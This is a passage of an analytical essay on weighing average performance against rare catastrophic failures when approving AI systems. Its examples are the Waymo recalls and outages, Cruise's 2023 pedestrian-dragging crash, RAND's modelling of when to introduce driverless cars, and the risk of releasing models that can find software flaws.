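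Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo then issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. One concerned how the cars handle closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerned how they handle hand signals, after a car following a police officer's directions lost sight of the officer and had a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

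An evaluator who looked only at crash rates would therefore have seen nothing wrong, and the published comparison leaves out freeways anyway. California responded to the kind of failure by applying a hard limit only to the roads where it happened. It left the taxis on city streets, where the evidence for them is good. This seems better than ignoring the incidents or taking every car off the road.

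In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had stepped out from between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica. The car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked, and the child walked to the kerb on her own, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. Waymo told NHTSA that her injuries were minor. The regulator is investigating whether the car should have been more cautious near a school at drop-off time.

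### The Cruise case

The most damaging failure of a driverless taxi so far involved Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over, as it would after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

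Pulling over is normally a safe fallback. It caused the harm here because the software did not register that someone was under the car. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar collision could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove as far as Waymo's has would have about 3 to 27 such collisions.

Weeks before the crash, Cruise had published figures showing that its cars had fewer collisions per mile than human ride-hailing drivers. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars, and NHTSA later fined it $1.5 million. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

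California also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, because the company had not properly disclosed the dragging. A regulator that has to rely on a company's reports can reasonably treat a hidden failure more harshly than the same failure honestly reported, so this case doesn't show regulators letting one rare failure outweigh a good average.

### Reasons to give catastrophe extra weight

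An average over many outcomes is a good guide only for someone who can survive the bad ones. Suppose an AI agent raises a company's value by 3% a month but has a 1% chance each month of destroying the company. The company's expected value grows by about 2% a month (0.99 × 1.03 = 1.0197), or about tenfold over ten years, but its chance of surviving that long is 30% (0.99¹²⁰). An investor with shares in 1,000 such companies would do very well, while the owner of a single one would probably lose everything. A loss that humanity could not recover from would put everyone in the single owner's position.

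The best reply to this argument is that it doesn't apply to many irreversible losses. A death in a driverless car is irreversible, but so is a death in a car with a human driver. If driverless cars kill fewer people, irreversibility gives no reason to prefer human drivers. The argument is strong when a loss would destroy whoever bears it and nobody can spread the risk.

Limiting the probability of ruin is more workable than treating the worst losses as infinitely bad. Every option, including doing nothing, has some tiny chance of disaster, so if disaster were infinitely bad, every option would have an infinite expected loss and there would be no way to choose between them.

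Another argument is that copies of one model fail together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each employ a pharmacist who makes a certain dosing error once in 1,000 days. On a typical day, the hospitals make about one such error in total. If they all use the same AI system instead, and an unusual drug label causes it to make that error once in 1,000 days, there are no errors for nearly three years and then 1,000 in a day. The average is the same, but the harm is probably greater because there may not be enough antidote or intensive-care beds for 1,000 patients at once.

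Waymo's cars have failed together several times. All the cars with the September 2025 software had the school-bus fault, and seven cars drove into closed lanes on the same day. The cars failed together in a different way on a Saturday in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for help at once that a backlog formed. Cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended its service in the city until the following evening (Fortune, *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout*, 2025).

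A backlog like this can grow quickly. If remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 100 arrive, 1,800 are waiting after half an hour, and the next car to join the queue will wait 45 minutes. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult for a system that handles each car in isolation. Testing one car at a thousand dark traffic lights would not have revealed the problem.

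On the other hand, an analyst can account for joint failures without giving them special weight, by calculating the loss for the whole fleet instead of for each car. Copies can also improve together. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks, and nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers that fast. But updates can also spread faults to every car. The school-bus fault itself arrived in a software release, and violations continued after the update.

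Estimates of rare losses are also poor. If an evaluator sees five irreversible failures in 10,000 requests, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.6 to 11.7 per 10,000. B's expected loss would then be between 0.17 and 1.2 units per request, and A is still the better choice at either end of that range. If the test had only 400 requests and no irreversible failures, B would seem to lose about 0.01 units per request, but by the rule of three its loss could be as high as 7.5. An evaluator who used the observed figure would choose B without knowing the risk.

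A defender of expected loss would answer that the evaluator has calculated it incorrectly. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system fails irreversibly once in 10,000 requests and a 10% chance that it does so once in 100. If each failure causes a loss of 1,000 units, the more likely rate gives an expected loss of 0.1 units per request, while averaging over both possibilities gives 1.09. Including the uncertainty makes the expected loss about 11 times higher, without giving catastrophes any extra weight. This is correct, but it requires someone to estimate honestly how likely the worse failure rates are, and people under pressure to launch a product tend to use only the rate they think most likely. A safety margin is a crude substitute, but it is easier to enforce.

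### Reasons to trust the average

Waiting for a safer system has victims too. In *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND report, the researchers modelled American road deaths under two policies. One allows driverless cars on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives an example of each:

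| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than humans | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the case where the cars are introduced early, they are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, partly because they learn from the additional driving. Kalra and Groves tried 500 scenarios with different assumptions about the cars and how people would adopt them. Introducing the cars early saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the short run in most of them.

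A critic can question whether a regulator would know that a car is 10% safer. Proving even a 20% improvement in the death rate would take about 11 billion miles, as described earlier, so a regulator who aimed for "slightly better than humans" could easily approve a car that was slightly worse. Kalra herself warned that one crash could cause a backlash that stops the whole industry, and she thought the right moment was probably somewhere between the two policies. (RAND discloses that her husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, and says that he did not influence the report.)

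The table allows a rough estimate of how much the backlash matters. Suppose a backlash would wipe out all the benefits of early introduction until 2070, and late introduction carried no such risk. Early introduction would save more lives on average if the chance of a backlash was below 47% (1 − 580,000/1,100,000). That is a generous margin, though Cruise's collapse shows that a single company does face this risk.

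Waymo's record makes a delay on city streets look more harmful than it did in 2017. Its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes over 271.3 million miles than average human drivers would have had, or about one fewer every 5 million miles. A regulator who took them all off the road because of the school-bus violations would have to weigh the additional crashes against the danger to children. No such figure exists for freeways, which makes California's ban there easier to defend.

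Critics of giving rare catastrophes extra weight also argue that people fear new kinds of failure out of proportion to the harm they cause. The psychologist Paul Slovic showed in the 1980s that people tend to dread a hazard more if it is unfamiliar and seems beyond their control, even if it kills few people. Acting on such fears can cause deaths. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,600 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the September 11, 2001, attacks because they drove instead of flying.

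Something similar may be happening in Austin. The school district has reported thousands of illegal passes of school buses in one school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). Two federal agencies are investigating the few by Waymo vehicles.

However, Waymo's cars are a small part of Austin's traffic, so the counts do not show that they pass buses less often per mile than people do. A software fault that makes one car pass a bus may also be present in thousands of others, so investigating that car can lead to a fix for all of them, whereas a human driver's mistake reveals something about only that driver. A regulator can therefore treat an unfamiliar failure as more urgent to investigate without counting the resulting injury as worse.

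Developers can also manipulate severity weights. B's developer could argue for a weight of 60 units for an irreversible failure, A's developer could argue for 100, and each developer's system would win under the weight it proposed. The temptation is strongest after the results are in, when everyone knows which weight would change the verdict.

But an unweighted average is weighted too, since it counts every failure equally. A buyer can limit the manipulation by fixing the weights before testing, or by publishing the break-even figure instead of the weights. It is much easier to agree that a lost customer database costs more than $4,000 than to agree on the exact cost.

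Finally, a better average often brings fewer severe failures too. Waymo's reduction is larger for serious injuries than for injuries overall. Its cars also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, so the better average did not come from shifting risk onto people on foot. A driver that keeps to the speed limit and never gets drunk or tired avoids the causes of many minor crashes and many fatal ones. If most systems were like this, evaluators would seldom go wrong by choosing the more accurate one.

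The pattern holds best for failures that share causes with the common ones. Waymo cut injury crashes at junctions by 96% but front-to-rear crashes by only 48%, so even a single system can improve unevenly. Cruise's car mistook a person underneath it for a side impact, which a human driver would be unlikely to do, so the company's low collision rate was little evidence of that risk. In one case, the psychiatric chatbots described at the start became more accurate but recognized slightly fewer emergencies. Buyers can reasonably expect severe failures to become rarer as the average improves, but they should check.

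### Approving a product and judging a capability

The three rules help someone decide whether to use a system, but they don't help determine whether a model has a dangerous capability. That is a question of fact, and weighing good results against bad ones can't settle it. A few successes establish the capability, as in the hacking tests described earlier, and failed attempts don't offset them the way safe miles offset a crash.

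A company or government deciding what to do about a model's ability to find software flaws has to weigh the benefits against the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose that access to the model saves businesses $10 billion a year, because they find flaws in their software before criminals do, but might also enable an attack costing $1 trillion. The expected benefit and loss are equal if the chance of that attack is 1% a year. Regulators can judge a driverless taxi by comparing its record over millions of miles with a human benchmark. For the model, they may be able to say only that the chance of an attack is between 0.1% and 10% a year, so a comparison of expected benefit and loss could support either allowing or restricting access.

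Extra caution is easier to justify in that position, but evaluators and officials may both apply it. If evaluators exaggerate a model's ability as a precaution, and officials then give catastrophe extra weight, nobody can tell how much caution went into the decision. It would be better for evaluators to report what the model did, how often and under what conditions, and leave the weighing to whoever makes the decision.

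The limit should also be stricter when no one can stop the system after its first bad failure. California suspended Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Waymo can update every car because it owns them all. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has similar control, although it cannot undo an attack that has already happened. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer cannot recall it. A staged release with close monitoring may therefore be enough for a model on the developer's servers, but a downloadable model needs to meet the hard limit before release.
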